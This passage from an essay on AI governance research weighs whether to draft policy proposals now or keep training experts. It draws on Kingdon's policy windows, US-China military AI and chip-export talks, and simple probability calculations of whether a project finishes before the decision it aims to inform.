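Military AI governance seems to need concrete scenarios rather than a treaty clause. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there were still too few scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. Without them, drafters can require "human control" but can't tell whether a tired officer who approves 200 machine recommendations an hour meets that requirement.

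Even a text that both sides want can be delayed. The two countries' armed forces were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreements within the US administration slowed it down, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### When a window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers an explanation of why some ready proposals become law and others do not. Based largely on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, it describes three streams that run mostly independently: officials' shifting attention to problems, specialists' work on proposals, and the political mood, which changes with elections, public opinion and the people in office. A policy window is a period, usually short, when somebody can bring all three together.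 The window closes when officials believe they have dealt with the problem, lose interest, or leave their jobs.

On this account, specialists often have to start on a solution before the problem arises. They develop a proposal, make it workable and get colleagues used to it, then attach it to a problem when one becomes prominent. Some windows open on a schedule, as when a law is due for renewal, but others follow accidents, whose timing nobody can predict.

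The incident channel addressed a visible problem and had enough political will behind it for an agreement in principle, but it still needed a detailed proposal, so more drafting could help. A verified limit on training already had a detailed proposal but lacked political will. Its supporters probably gain more from persuading politicians than from refining another article of the treaty.

The researcher with the chip-smuggling study could also have had a chance to influence policy. Alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips was under scrutiny just before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times, and the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese access to advanced processors through overseas data centres. An official working on either issue might well have read her study, if it was finished. But TechRadar also quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's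 H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China is closer than he thought, officials could become interested in her study just as chip smuggling stops mattering.

Kingdon's account works better in hindsight than as a forecast, because anyone can say whether the window was open once they know whether the proposal succeeded. A researcher who plans around windows should therefore write down beforehand what she would count as one, such as a named official asking for options or a government setting a date for talks.

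### How long a project can take

A project is no help if it finishes after the decision. In this illustrative calculation, the key decision has the same chance h of coming each year, and the project takes n years. Then

chance of being ready in time = (1 − h)ⁿ

| Length of project | h = 5 per cent | h = 20 per cent | h = 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Three years | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
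| Five years | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| How much more valuable the five-year project must be than the one-year project | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 7.7 times |

At 20 per cent a year, a five-year project has to be about 2.4 times as valuable as a one-year project to be worth choosing (0.80 ÷ 0.33). Plenty of projects could meet that threshold, though far fewer would at 40 per cent. For example, a tested way to verify what chips are doing might easily be worth more than twice as much as a short paper on the need for one.

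The calculation treats a late project as worthless, which is too harsh if similar decisions come up again. If a late result keeps half its value, the one-year project is worth 0.90 and the five-year project 0.66, so the longer one needs to be only about 1.4 times as valuable to match it. For example, California's governor vetoed the state's first AI safety bill, but a second became law a year later, and work that missed the first could still help with the second.

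Researchers also have some control over the yearly chance. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official learns little from a 20 per cent forecast about whether a particular action would change that chance. A finished proposal may make a decision more likely, as good verification might make a treaty more likely.

When an opportunity to influence policy opens, researchers may have only weeks to use it. The White House announced the incident channel on 25 September, and the next talks were due nine weeks later. A one-year study started on the day of the announcement would have finished about ten months after the talks, but someone who already had a forty-page draft could have cut it to two pages and still had two months to find a reader.

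### The case for continuing to prepare

Dafoe's original advice still has force, because an opportunity to make policy doesn't guarantee lasting results. The 1946 plan for atomic energy became American policy but still failed, and the American reporting threshold for large AI models lasted less than fifteen months. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. If he is right, ambitious draft plans will go unused.

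Drafts also go out of date. Suppose a one-year draft stays usable for three years, and the decision has a 20 per cent chance of coming each year. The chance that the decision arrives while the draft is usable is

0.8 × (1 − 0.8³) ≈ 0.39

which is less than half the 0.80 in the table. An expert who takes five years to train but then stays useful has a 0.33 chance of being ready in time. If the draft lasts only two years, its chance falls to 0.29 and the expert comes out ahead, assuming both would help equally. A drafter can improve the odds by revising the text every year, which is much cheaper than starting again, but someone has to pay for the revisions.

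A field that puts everyone on this year's texts will also have fewer trained people for later ones. If a year of training makes the field's later work more productive by a share g, waiting a year before drafting pays only if

(1 − h) × (1 + g) > 1

At 20 per cent a year, g must be above 25 per cent, which is a lot to expect from a year of training. At 5 per cent, it need only be slightly above 5 per cent. So people who expect the main decisions in the 2040s have good reason to keep training, and those who expect them by 2030 have good reason to start drafting plans. Published forecasts support both timelines. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, while the median forecast in the large survey of AI researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median a year before.

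People can draft plans before they agree on when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to military contingencies, for which planners prepare responses without first agreeing on the odds. Drafting also trains people, much as writing about the chip supply chain made Khan an expert on it.

A stronger reason to hold back is that officials in a hurry may adopt whatever draft is available. A weak definition of an incident could then pass from one agreement to the next, as the 10²⁶ threshold did from an executive order to a state law. Drafters should have critics look for flaws in the text before an official needs it. If there hasn't been time for that, it is safer to give officials a short list of options, with the problems of each, than a polished clause.

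By these tests, it makes sense to write reporting thresholds, audit standards and evaluators' contracts now. For a treaty, time may be better spent finding out whether the verification methods work, because that takes years and a drafter can change the text much faster.

### Whether AI can shorten lead times

AI tools might allow a field to write more without giving up training. The clearest example in AI governance is the forecasting study by Sarma and colleagues, which language models largely drafted. It still went through many iterations, and its authors thank 20 people for feedback, as well as RAND's own editors and reviewers. The study shows that a research organisation is willing to publish work written this way, but one study can't show how long the same people would have taken without the models.

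AI can also help with checking. The reader who corrected the head of CeSIA about the United Nations submissions used a model to go through them all, and probably wouldn't have done so for a comment without one. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the task was searching documents rather than deciding what a policy should be.

Much of the time in governance research is spent on things that faster drafting doesn't speed up, such as getting an interview with an official, waiting for a company to grant access, or testing a device on real chips. Suppose a three-year project is half reading and writing and half waiting and testing, and the decision has a 20 per cent chance of being made each year. If AI makes the reading and writing five times faster, the project takes 1.8 years, and its chance of being ready in time rises from 0.51 to 0.67. Even if reading and writing took no time,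 the chance would be only 0.72.

The same tools may also bring the decision forward, since AI companies use them to build the next models. If the yearly chance of the decision being made rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the 1.8-year project would have a 0.53 probability of being ready in time, about the same as the three-year project had at 20 per cent.
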